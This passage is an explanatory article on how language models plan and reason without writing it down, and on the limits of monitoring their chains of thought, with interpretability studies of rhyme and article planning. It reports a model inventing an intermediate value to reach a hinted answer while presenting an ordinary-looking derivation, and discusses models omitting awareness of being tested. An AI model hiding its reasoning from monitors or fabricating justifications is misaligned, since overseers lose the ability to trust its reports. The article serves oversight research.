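# Detecting planning and reasoning that a language model does not write down

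## What a reader of the written reasoning cannot see

Large language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Most of the strongest models now write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers usually have a second model read it to catch cheating, sabotage and other unwanted behaviour. But much of a model's computation never appears in the text. A model can select a rhyme long before it reaches the end of the line, or work out an intermediate fact without stating it. Its activations can represent the conversation as a test even when its text doesn't mention one. Researchers look for this unwritten computation in the numbers inside the network.

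### One forward pass

The network runs once for each token it produces. This run, called a forward pass, takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in the network's vocabulary. A small program outside the network then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes.

Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer. It converts each token of the text into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and carries these vectors up through a stack of layers, often several dozen. No layer overwrites the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result. The running total at a token position is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer updates the vector x at position i in two steps:

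xᵢ ← xᵢ + Attention(x₁, x₂, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ ← xᵢ + MLP(xᵢ)

Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to every position up to and including i, then adds the weighted sum of what those positions hold to xᵢ. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, an output layer multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one row per token, and the resulting scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. The network's activations are the numbers it computes internally on a particular input, though the word usually means the residual-stream vector at one layer and position.

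In this design, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. A later position can use an intermediate result that never became a word, because attention at layer 30 operates on the vectors that arrive at that layer rather than on the text. But the results of layer 60 can't reach layer 10 at any position unless the model first turns them into a token.

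To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in one pass, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then, in higher layers, from Texas to Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the model identifies Texas only above the layers that link states to capitals, it cannot complete the second step in that pass. If a model had 80 layers and each such step used 25 of them, three steps would fit into one pass but a fourth would not (real models do not divide the work so neatly). Writing down an intermediate step, such as "Texas", feeds it into the bottom layer of the next pass, so all 80 layers are available for finding the capital.

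### When reading the text is enough

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, uses this limit to argue for reading chains of thought. When a task requires a long enough series of dependent steps, a transformer has to write down some of the reasoning it uses, because the text serves as its working memory. The paper also claims that people can, by default, understand this written reasoning. That claim rests on habits the model acquires from training on human writing, not on the architecture, and a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings.

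Korbak and colleagues also distinguish a model's need to think out loud from its propensity to do so, since models often write out their reasoning on tasks they could manage without it. Both help a text monitor, which is a person or model that looks for a target behaviour by reading what the monitored model writes. But the propensity can fade when training changes, and on an easy task, text that shows no sign of the target behaviour is weak evidence that the model did no other reasoning.

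In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues distinguished tasks where a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer from tasks where it does not. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), they argued that earlier demonstrations of misleading chains of thought came from the second kind of task, where the model had already computed its answer and the text only justified it afterward. On tasks that do require the text, Emmons and colleagues found that monitoring was perfect or nearly perfect.

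Bürger and colleagues then found failures in the supposedly safe cases, where the model needs a chain of thought to answer correctly. They gave open models of up to 31 billion parameters hard classification tasks, including a thyroid diagnosis with ten possible answers and 22 facts about each patient. They kept the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought, which rules out that the reasoning only justified an answer the model had already reached. Then they deleted one fact from the prompt and compared thousands of answers sampled with and without that fact.

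Write p₁ for the share of runs that reach the right diagnosis when the prompt contains the fact, and p₀ for the share when it does not. Then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is a lower bound on the share of right answers that the fact helped to bring about. If a model is right in 50% of runs with the fact and 40% without it, R is 0.2. A monitorable chain of thought should use the fact as a reason in at least that share of the right answers, so the monitorability score is the observed share divided by R, capped at 1. For the model Qwen3-8B, R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a record field named "query on thyroxine". A second model, acting as judge, almost never found the text reasoning from either, and both scores came out close to zero.

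In a follow-up, the researchers let the model reason without the fact, froze that reasoning once the answer had settled, and then added the fact to the prompt. The answer moved by about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore works through the reasoning that the model needs to write, even though the written reasoning does not mention this influence.

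The experiments use harmless tasks and fairly small models, and the method gives rates over many runs, so it can't be used to judge a single run. Bürger and colleagues conjecture that the text becomes reliable once a behaviour takes many consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it, so they do not dismiss necessity as worthless. Emmons and colleagues very likely tested behaviours of this kind. A bias that changes a diagnosis takes far less reasoning than a plan to sabotage a codebase. Korbak and colleagues concede that it is an open question whether the worst harms all need long reasoning.

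### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness and monitorability are easily confused. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable for a given behaviour if a monitor can reliably detect that behaviour by reading it. A chain of thought that omits nearly all of the computation could still be monitorable for sabotage, as long as it mentions sabotage whenever the model attempts any. A monitor without the expertise to follow the reasoning could also miss sabotage in a perfectly faithful chain of thought.

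Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, met something close to the second case. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analyse code for security holes, and then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It matched the human grade 42% of the time, where always guessing "correct" would have scored 53%. Yet experiments on the model's activations gave some evidence that a stated reasoning step did influence the verdict. In another of their studies, on questions with a hint from a supposed authority, a monitor correctly told which answers the hint had changed. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so nobody could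 say whether the text was faithful. (A rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor, which takes some of the shine off its success.)

Monitorability is the more practical target for oversight, because a monitor has a definite behaviour to detect and its misses can be counted. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes two components of it: legibility, whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains the reasoning that the answer needs. Unwritten computation is a failure of coverage. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which overseers can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its outputs and any other available evidence. That definition allows for internal monitors, which read the monitored model's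 activations.

### Four kinds of hidden computation

Four kinds of computation escape the argument from necessity.

(a) A model can carry out reasoning steps within a single forward pass without writing them down, if they fit into its layers. In the Dallas question, it uses Texas without stating it. It can also plan a word ahead, as when it writes "an" because "accountant" is coming next. One way to trace such cases is an attribution graph, which shows which internal features raised or lowered others on a single prompt.

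(b) A model can spread steps over uninformative tokens, such as dots or the numbers in a count, so that the reader sees only this filler. Each extra token gives the network another position to compute at. Filler tokens therefore let it compute more in parallel, but the longest chain of dependent steps must still fit within the network's layers.

(c) Some models pass reasoning on as vectors, because designers can choose to let information return to the lower layers. A model with a latent chain of thought takes a vector, instead of a word, as its next input. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it writes anything. AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of its May 2026 report on oversight, and found them divided over whether such designs will replace reasoning in text. The amount of text may not show how these designs affect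 oversight. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared models from the Ouro family at four and eight loops on eight tasks, and found no significant correlation between changes in monitorability and changes in the length of the chain of thought.

(d) A model may hold beliefs or aims that its readable text omits. "Belief" and "aim" here mean only internal representations that affect the output as a belief or an aim would. The chain of thought is fluent and relevant but leaves something out. Because it looks complete, readers get no warning of the omission, as they would from a row of dots. The patient's sex in the thyroid experiment is a mild case of something similar. A more serious case would be a model whose activations represent its situation as a safety test while its text discusses only the task.

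### The basic tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations, and it can find only properties they chose to label. To look for the state in the Dallas question, they would collect activations from many prompts about cities and label each one with its state. They would then fit a vector w and a number b so that w·x + b, where x is the activation vector, is high for Texas and low for other states, and test the probe on new prompts. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

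The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to a vector from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and returns a ranked list of tokens. If "Texas" topped the list at layer 40 and "Austin" at layer 60, that would suggest two steps in the expected order. The lens tends to work badly in early layers, whose vectors are not yet in the format the output layer uses, and it works poorly for any idea that has no one-token name.

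In activation patching, researchers replace an activation with one from another run and see whether the output changes to match. They might run the model on the Dallas question and on the same question about Seattle, copy the vector at one layer and position from the Seattle run into the Dallas run, and then run the remaining layers. If the answer switches from Austin to Olympia, the copied vector contained information that determines the answer. That information may have been "Washington" or only "Seattle", so it matters how late in the layers the swap still works.

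Steering pushes a model towards a concept by adding a vector v to an activation x, so that x becomes x + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v by averaging the activations over texts that involve the concept and subtracting the average over texts that do not. They can also remove the part of x that lies along v, which is one form of ablation. A strong enough push in almost any direction disturbs the output, so a fair test includes random vectors of the same size.

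### Decodable, causal, doing the job

Evidence for hidden reasoning comes in three strengths, and researchers do not always specify which they have. The weakest is that a probe can decode the information from the model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, discuss the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and a probe could find it there. But the model does not use this information to choose the next word, "is", which it can predict without knowing the capital.

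Changing the representation and watching the output gives better evidence. If researchers ablate the representation of "Austin" at the word "Texas", the model may no longer write "Austin" two words later. That would show that the representation causes the word, but not that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen define planning as a representation of a later word that causes the word to appear and also shapes the words before it so that it fits, and the representation of "Austin" did not shape "is".

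The strongest evidence of unwritten planning or reasoning is that a representation does the specific job claimed for it, so the test depends on the claim. For a planned word, changing the plan should also change the words leading up to it so that they fit the new one. For a bridge entity such as Texas, replacing its representation with that of another state should make the model output that state's capital.

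The results of the security study by Li and colleagues are easy to overrate. Their probes recovered from the activations whether the model's reasoning contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability, with scores between 0.84 and 0.98. But the researchers recorded the activations while the model reread its own finished text, and classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may have picked up only what was already written. Ablating the direction for "identifies a vulnerability" changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, so the direction probably has a modest effect.

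### More reasoning without writing

In late 2025, the outlook for monitoring models by reading their chains of thought was fairly good. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* said this could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but it also reported an industry-wide worry that the advantage might not last if training changes or scaling continues.

The part of that advantage that depends on models needing to write out their reasoning has shrunk in the year since. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests of models, including one that measured the hardest mathematics problems a model can solve without writing any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI presented in September 2026, solved problems that would take a strong contest student about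 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty for a person, and they come from mathematics, where a model may have more practice than it has at tasks such as planning an intrusion. Even so, a task that forced a model to show its steps a year ago may no longer do so.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, reports that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as a base model's perplexity falls, meaning that the model predicts text better. Some changes of architecture also improve it. Developers aim for lower perplexity when they train a larger model on more data, so they can make a model better at silent reasoning without intending to. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but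 expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

Architecture is the more disputed cause. In October 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI reported, in *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, that OpenAI had changed its models' design so that they compute for longer before each token of the chain of thought. More computation per token would loosen the limit in the Dallas example, where the model had only 80 layers between one word and the next. OpenAI had rejected an earlier press account of a new technique in Astra that might make its reasoning less transparent. According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Modele AI coraz trudniej monitorować. "Wypływamy na nieznane wody"*, OpenAI denies that any of Astra's reasoning runs in a layer hidden from its overseers. The company admits that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors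 did, but says it did not intend this.

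## Tracing a planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming verse is a convenient place to look for unwritten planning, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and also make sense, and a writer who ignores the rhyme until then may find that no word fits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, writes rhymes. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and asked it to complete the couplet. Picking the most likely token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

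The model might have improvised, writing six words without regard for the rhyme and then searching for a seventh that fit them and rhymed with "grab it". Or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written towards it. Both routes produce the same text, so the couplet alone can't show which one the model took. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the researchers expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. This makes it less likely that they found a plan because they hoped to.

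### Substitutes for the MLPs

To trace the steps that led to "rabbit", the researchers needed units they could name. An MLP consists of neurons that each output one number, but Lindsey and colleagues started from the view that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. In addition, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a readable concept is usually a combination of many neurons, each applying its own nonlinear function, so a trace through them can grow too large to follow.

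A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It receives the same input and learns to predict the same output, but it uses a larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as capital cities or the state of Texas.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If xℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations aℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷℓ are

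aℓ = JumpReLU(Eℓ xℓ)

ŷℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ aℓ

Here Eℓ is the matrix that encodes the input into features, and each D is a matrix that decodes features into output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷℓ and the true MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero.

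Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers at once, which shortens the chains a researcher has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. But the real model may work in steps, with Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and the shorter path would hide this.

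The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Errors of that size add up over the layers. Ameisen and colleagues also studied a smaller 18-layer research model, where the error was about 11.5%. Even there, when they replaced the MLPs with transcoders, the model chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, after they had removed the easy ones.

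### From features to a graph

Because the substitute cannot take the model's place on its own, Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the gap between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a constant. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes. They feed into other nodes, but nothing feeds into them, and nobody can interpret them.

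The researchers also freeze two things at their values from the original run: the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Between one feature and the next, it only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers. Effects are therefore linear, and the effect of feature s on feature t has a definite size:

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

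w(s→t) = Σℓ dₛ,ℓᵀ Jℓ eₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ,ℓ is the vector s writes at layer ℓ per unit of activation, and eₜ is the vector t reads with. Jℓ carries a vector from the position of s at layer ℓ to the position and layer of t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The sum runs from the layer of s to the last layer before t. All the edges into t add up to t's input before the threshold.

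A toy graph with invented numbers has three nodes: R, a feature for the rhyme sound, P, a feature for "rabbit" at the line break, and O, the output score for "rabbit". Let R have an activation of 2, and let the weights be 1.5 from R to P, 0.8 from P to O and 0.3 from R straight to O. Then

A(R→P) = 2 × 1.5 = 3

A(P→O) = 3 × 0.8 = 2.4

A(R→O) = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6

P has no other input, and 3 is above its threshold of 1, so its activation is 3. The score for "rabbit" is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3, and 80% of it comes through the planned word. Setting P to zero would cut the score to 0.6, and setting it to −3 would cut it to −1.8. Such sums can mislead when a change in input takes P below its threshold. If R fell from 2 to 0.6, P would receive 0.9 and switch off, and the score would drop to 0.18. Reducing R to 30% of its old value would therefore reduce the score to 6% of its old value.

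Real graphs can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues rescale the edges into each node so that their sizes sum to 1. They then calculate each node's influence by multiplying the edge sizes along every path from the node to the output and adding up the results. In the toy graph, P has an influence of 0.8 and R has 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, which typically removes nine in ten nodes. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so they read the texts that activate each feature, label the feature and merge similar features into groups.

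Lindsey and colleagues label and group features by hand because none of the automatic groupings they tried was good enough. Hand labels can be wrong, as they found with addition. There they could check a feature against every possible sum, and they discovered that they had mislabeled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. They could not check the concepts in a poem this way. However, they fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they could not adjust them to suit the results.

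A graph built this way is still a hypothesis about the original model. On a sample of 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the corrected copy, the results matched fairly well one layer later and much less well after many layers.

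### A rabbit at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the word "rabbit", and much of it led to the newline token just before the second line. The token "it" at the end of "grab it" activated features for the rhyme sound. Those features activated others for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, which promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line, seven words later. So both candidates were active before the model had written any of the line.

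The candidate features were ordinary ones that also respond when the model reads the word. They might have been active only because the carrot in the first line brought up rabbits as a topic, without any plan to end the second line with "rabbit". The graph cannot rule this out, so the case for planning depends on the interventions.

The "rabbit" features at the newline can affect the last word only if attention carries their information to the end of the line. The graph measures how much arrives this way, but because the attention is frozen, it does not explain why attention at the end of the line goes back to the newline. Ameisen and colleagues show how serious this gap can be with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt". Their graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but omits the important step, where attention selects this word because "Aunt"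 came before it. They say they concentrated on cases where the interesting computation happens outside attention. In the couplet, the graph traces the choice of candidate words well, but does not show what makes attention retrieve them.

### Changing the planned word

The researchers then changed features at the newline in Haiku itself. To suppress a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its normal activation, usually −10. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives results for two versions of each test. In one, the model continued the second line from "like a starving". In the other, it wrote the whole second line, and the researchers used 500 samples to estimate how often the line ended in each word.

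| Change at the newline | Continuation of "like a starving" | Final word of a fresh line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | crab, it 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3% | it 30%, gift 1%, bit 1% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
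| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5% | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

The middle column is evidence of forward planning, since the earlier words stay the same and only the ending can change. With "rabbit" suppressed, "habit" rises from 19% to 95%, although "like a starving habit" is close to nonsense. A model that chose its last word to fit "starving" would be unlikely to pick "habit". The word was already active at the newline as the second candidate, and it replaced "rabbit".

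When the rhyme features are suppressed, the model still ends the line with an animal that could be starving, such as a jaguar or a cobra, but the word no longer rhymes. The activations of the "rabbit" and "habit" features also fall below a tenth of their normal level, as the graph predicts. That drop is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, their interventions are almost bound to confirm a direct edge when attention is frozen. The indirect effects further along are more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues rely most on what the model then writes.

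The interventions were up to 15 times a feature's normal strength and might have just disrupted the model. To test this, the researchers applied the intervention that favours "green" at each token in turn. It raised the probability of "green" only when applied at the newline. If general disruption were the cause, applying it at other tokens should have raised the probability too.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they have to intervene so strongly because their features capture only part of each mechanism. The rates in the table therefore measure what these features can do under strong intervention, not how much they contribute when the model runs normally.

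### The words before the rhyme

Backward planning requires that the planned word also shapes the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues traced a second graph, starting from "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features at the newline promoted features that respond just before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit", replacing the comparison with words that suit the new ending. This is the most direct evidence of backward planning in the study.

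The freshly written lines support backward planning. With "green" injected, the model produced endings such as "so youthful and green", and 73% of its lines ended with that word. When it had to continue from "like a starving", it had to fit the word in after that phrase, as in "gremlin green", and the three most likely continuations with "green" had a combined probability of 41%. The two tests used different injection strengths, so the gap between 41% and 73% is not a clean measurement. But backward planning predicts a gap in this direction, because the injected word should appear more often when the model has room to prepare for it.

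The samples also suggest that "rabbit" was more than a topic. With "rabbit" suppressed, the share of lines ending in the word fell from 22% to 2%, but one line still mentioned the animal: "The rabbit knew he really craved it". The distinction between topic and ending is less clear for "green", because some lines included an "orange-green sheen" or a question about whether the carrot was green or red. The injected "green" feature seems to have acted partly as a topic and partly as an ending.

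The traced plan also leaves about a third of the model's line endings unexplained. Without intervention, the model ended 34% of its lines in "it", as in "he just had to have it", and it still ended 30% that way when the researchers suppressed both the "rabbit" and "habit" features. The model may have improvised these endings, or planned them with features that the researchers did not identify.

To test whether the effect extended beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line on the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem opened with a silver moon, and the model's own second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote of "the path of a lone white rabbit". In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending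 in "a timid hare", as one would expect if the injected feature represented the animal rather than the word's spelling.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar pattern in a written chain of thought, where it matters more for a text monitor. They asked Haiku for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, and gave it a hint about the answer. The model worked backward from the hinted answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Someone reading the text would see only a derivation in the usual order, with the steps leading to the answer.

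### Half the poems and a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have no feature for the planned word, or that the model may not always plan. This matters for oversight because a graph with no planned word looks the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the model had no plan or the method missed one.

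The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight about a quarter of the time across all kinds of prompts, and the published cases are successes. They call these cases existence proofs and accept that the sample is biased. The cases can show that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how often models plan in general.

Some of the failures would matter to an overseer. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, in scrambled spelling, for code that steals passwords, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also show only active features by default. If a behaviour occurs because a feature was switched off, a researcher has to suspect that feature already and add it to the graph. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that if a safety audit using their method found nothing, this would be only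 slight evidence that the model is safe.

The computing and human time required are another obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for an open model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. They note that researchers train the transcoder only once and can then use it on every prompt they study. People must still analyze each prompt separately, which Anthropic said in March 2025 takes a few hours for a text of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues give a lower estimate, saying that an experienced person can often find the key mechanism in under ten minutes and the overall picture in an hour or two, before any follow-up tests. However, a chain of thought can run to thousands of words, and for texts of that length Anthropic proposes better methods and perhaps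 help from AI in reading the graphs.

All the rates for the couplet come from one closed model, so outsiders cannot rerun the interventions on it. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that Anthropic has since released for building attribution graphs on open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues use the website Neuronpedia to present replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that other language models plan rhymes with circuits similar to Haiku's.

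## Testing open models for planned words and rhymes

A rhyme is hard to plan because it comes at the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen started with an easier task, choosing "an" over "a" when a word such as "accountant" will come next. They tested five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training, and the count usually appears in the model's name, as in "14B".

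### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Each of the 458 prompts describes a profession or an object and stops before the article, as in "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "a" in 353 of them, so a model could score 77% by always writing "a". The 105 prompts that need "an" are therefore the better test. On these, the 0.6B and 1.7B models never wrote "an". The rate was higher at 4B, higher again at 8B, and above 80% at 14B.

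The small models can work out what comes next, but don't always choose earlier words to fit it. In a companion task, the prompt is an arithmetic problem about animals, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the model has to write "is" or "are" before it gives the number. The smallest models get the number right but still write "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then built attribution graphs, using a separate transcoder for each layer. In the 14B model's graph for the accountant prompt, features for accountants are active at the word "is". They activate features that raise the output score for "an". The accountant features carry only a small share of the total influence on the output, probably because much of the computation goes into predicting that some article comes next.

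To check the graphs against the models, the researchers changed the activity of planning features. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in five of the ten texts that activate it most. Where a model had correctly written "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Where it had wrongly written "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither zeroing nor multiplying the planning features had much effect on prompts that call for "a", which would be expected if the models write "a" by default and rely on planning features only for "an".

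Much of the planning features' influence on the article passes through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen found this by repeating the interventions with every other feature frozen, which left only the direct path from the planning features to the output. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the features hurt as often as it helped. This counts against a simpler explanation, that the direction for "accountant" happens to lie close to the direction that raises the output for "an". If a separate mechanism made both "a" and "an" more likely whenever an article was due, that overlap would favor "an" without the model having worked anything out from the noun.

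The model might also store "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case "an" would just be the first part of that unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", and a model seems unlikely to store "is 1 dog left" as a unit.

The ability is inconsistent, however. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model wrote "la" on more than 60% of the prompts that needed it, and the researchers found few planning features to intervene on. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Swapping planning features between ten Chinese prompts produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally did better. When the researchers boosted the English planning features in the middle of children's stories, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put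 "a" or "an" before it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan one common task at a time.

### Steering the answer to a question

*What's the plan?* tests the same choice between "a" and "an" with a method that takes less compute and needs no transcoder. The researchers wrote questions that strongly suggest one noun, such as "elephant", and paired each noun with one that takes the other article, such as "whale". To make a steering vector for each pair, they averaged the activations over 13 questions for each noun and took the difference. They then added the vector at a single token near the end of a new question about elephants. A switch to "whale" would be evidence of forward planning, and a switch from "an" to "a" before the noun would be evidence of backward planning.

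The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The nouns were harder to change, and on questions that strongly suggest one answer, steering produced the other noun much less often than a question about that noun would have. The plan is therefore probably not confined to one layer of one token.

One noun in each pair takes "an" and the other takes "a", so the steering vector also contains the difference between the articles. This is a weakness in the design, because steering might change the article directly and the noun might then change only to match it. The researchers tested this possibility only in a sum task with "is" and "are", and only on Google's Gemma-3-27B. In one question, there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, so the right answer is "are 3". Steering towards 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in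 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so in this case the vector carried the number as well as the verb. But this question was one of the best cases, and across all the test questions with the answer 3, steering changed the number only 9% of the time.

Differences in the prompts may account for much of why these results seem to conflict with those of Hanna and Ameisen, whose smallest models never wrote "an". The question-answering prompts open with one example of each article, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", and the researchers kept only questions that were easy for small models. Hanna and Ameisen's prompts each gave one random example, which used "a" about three-quarters of the time. A small model may be able to use the coming noun to choose its article when the prompt makes both articles likely, but default to "a" otherwise.

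### Steering towards another rhyme

For rhyme, the same study uses ten families of rhyming words, such as those in -ight or -ing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family, of which 85 went into the steering vectors and 20 into the tests. To steer from rhyme family 1 to rhyme family 2, the researchers computed

v = 1.5 × (x̄₂ − x̄₁)

where x̄₁ is the average activation, at one layer and position, over the 85 lines that end in family 1, and x̄₂ is the same average for family 2. A multiplier of 1 often works too, but they found 1.5 more consistent. They added v to one token, which was either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and kept the layer and position with the strongest effect.

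After a first line that ends in "a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B normally continues the couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an -ight rhyme, it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word on, four words before the rhyme.

When steered, most models reached the target rhyme about as often as they rhyme without steering, except for a couple that rhyme badly anyway. This is evidence of forward planning as the study defines it, in which an earlier activation encodes some property of a later word and helps cause the model to produce that word.

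*What's the plan?* used a regeneration test to find out whether the words leading up to the rhyme also prepare for it. The test removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model finish the second line. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", with no hint that a rhyme is due, the model might still write "trick". If it picks the right rhyme family more often than other families turn up by chance, the middle of the line favours that rhyme. Every model passed, and lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as much as ordinary lines favoured theirs. On this basis, the paper calls implicit planning universal in models from 1B parameters up.

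The test cannot show whether the model is preparing a rhyme sound or following a subject that the lines share. Lines that end in "night" or "light" tend to be about darkness and brightness, and a vector averaged over them will carry some of that meaning. A line about a golden glow may then end in "light" even if the model is not preparing a rhyme. The researchers rewrote the lines for some rhyme families where one final word dominated, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

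The models also seem to prepare a sound more than a particular word. Steering between "night" and "light", which belong to the same rhyme family, changed the chance of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Haiku, by contrast, had features for "rabbit" itself at the newline.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

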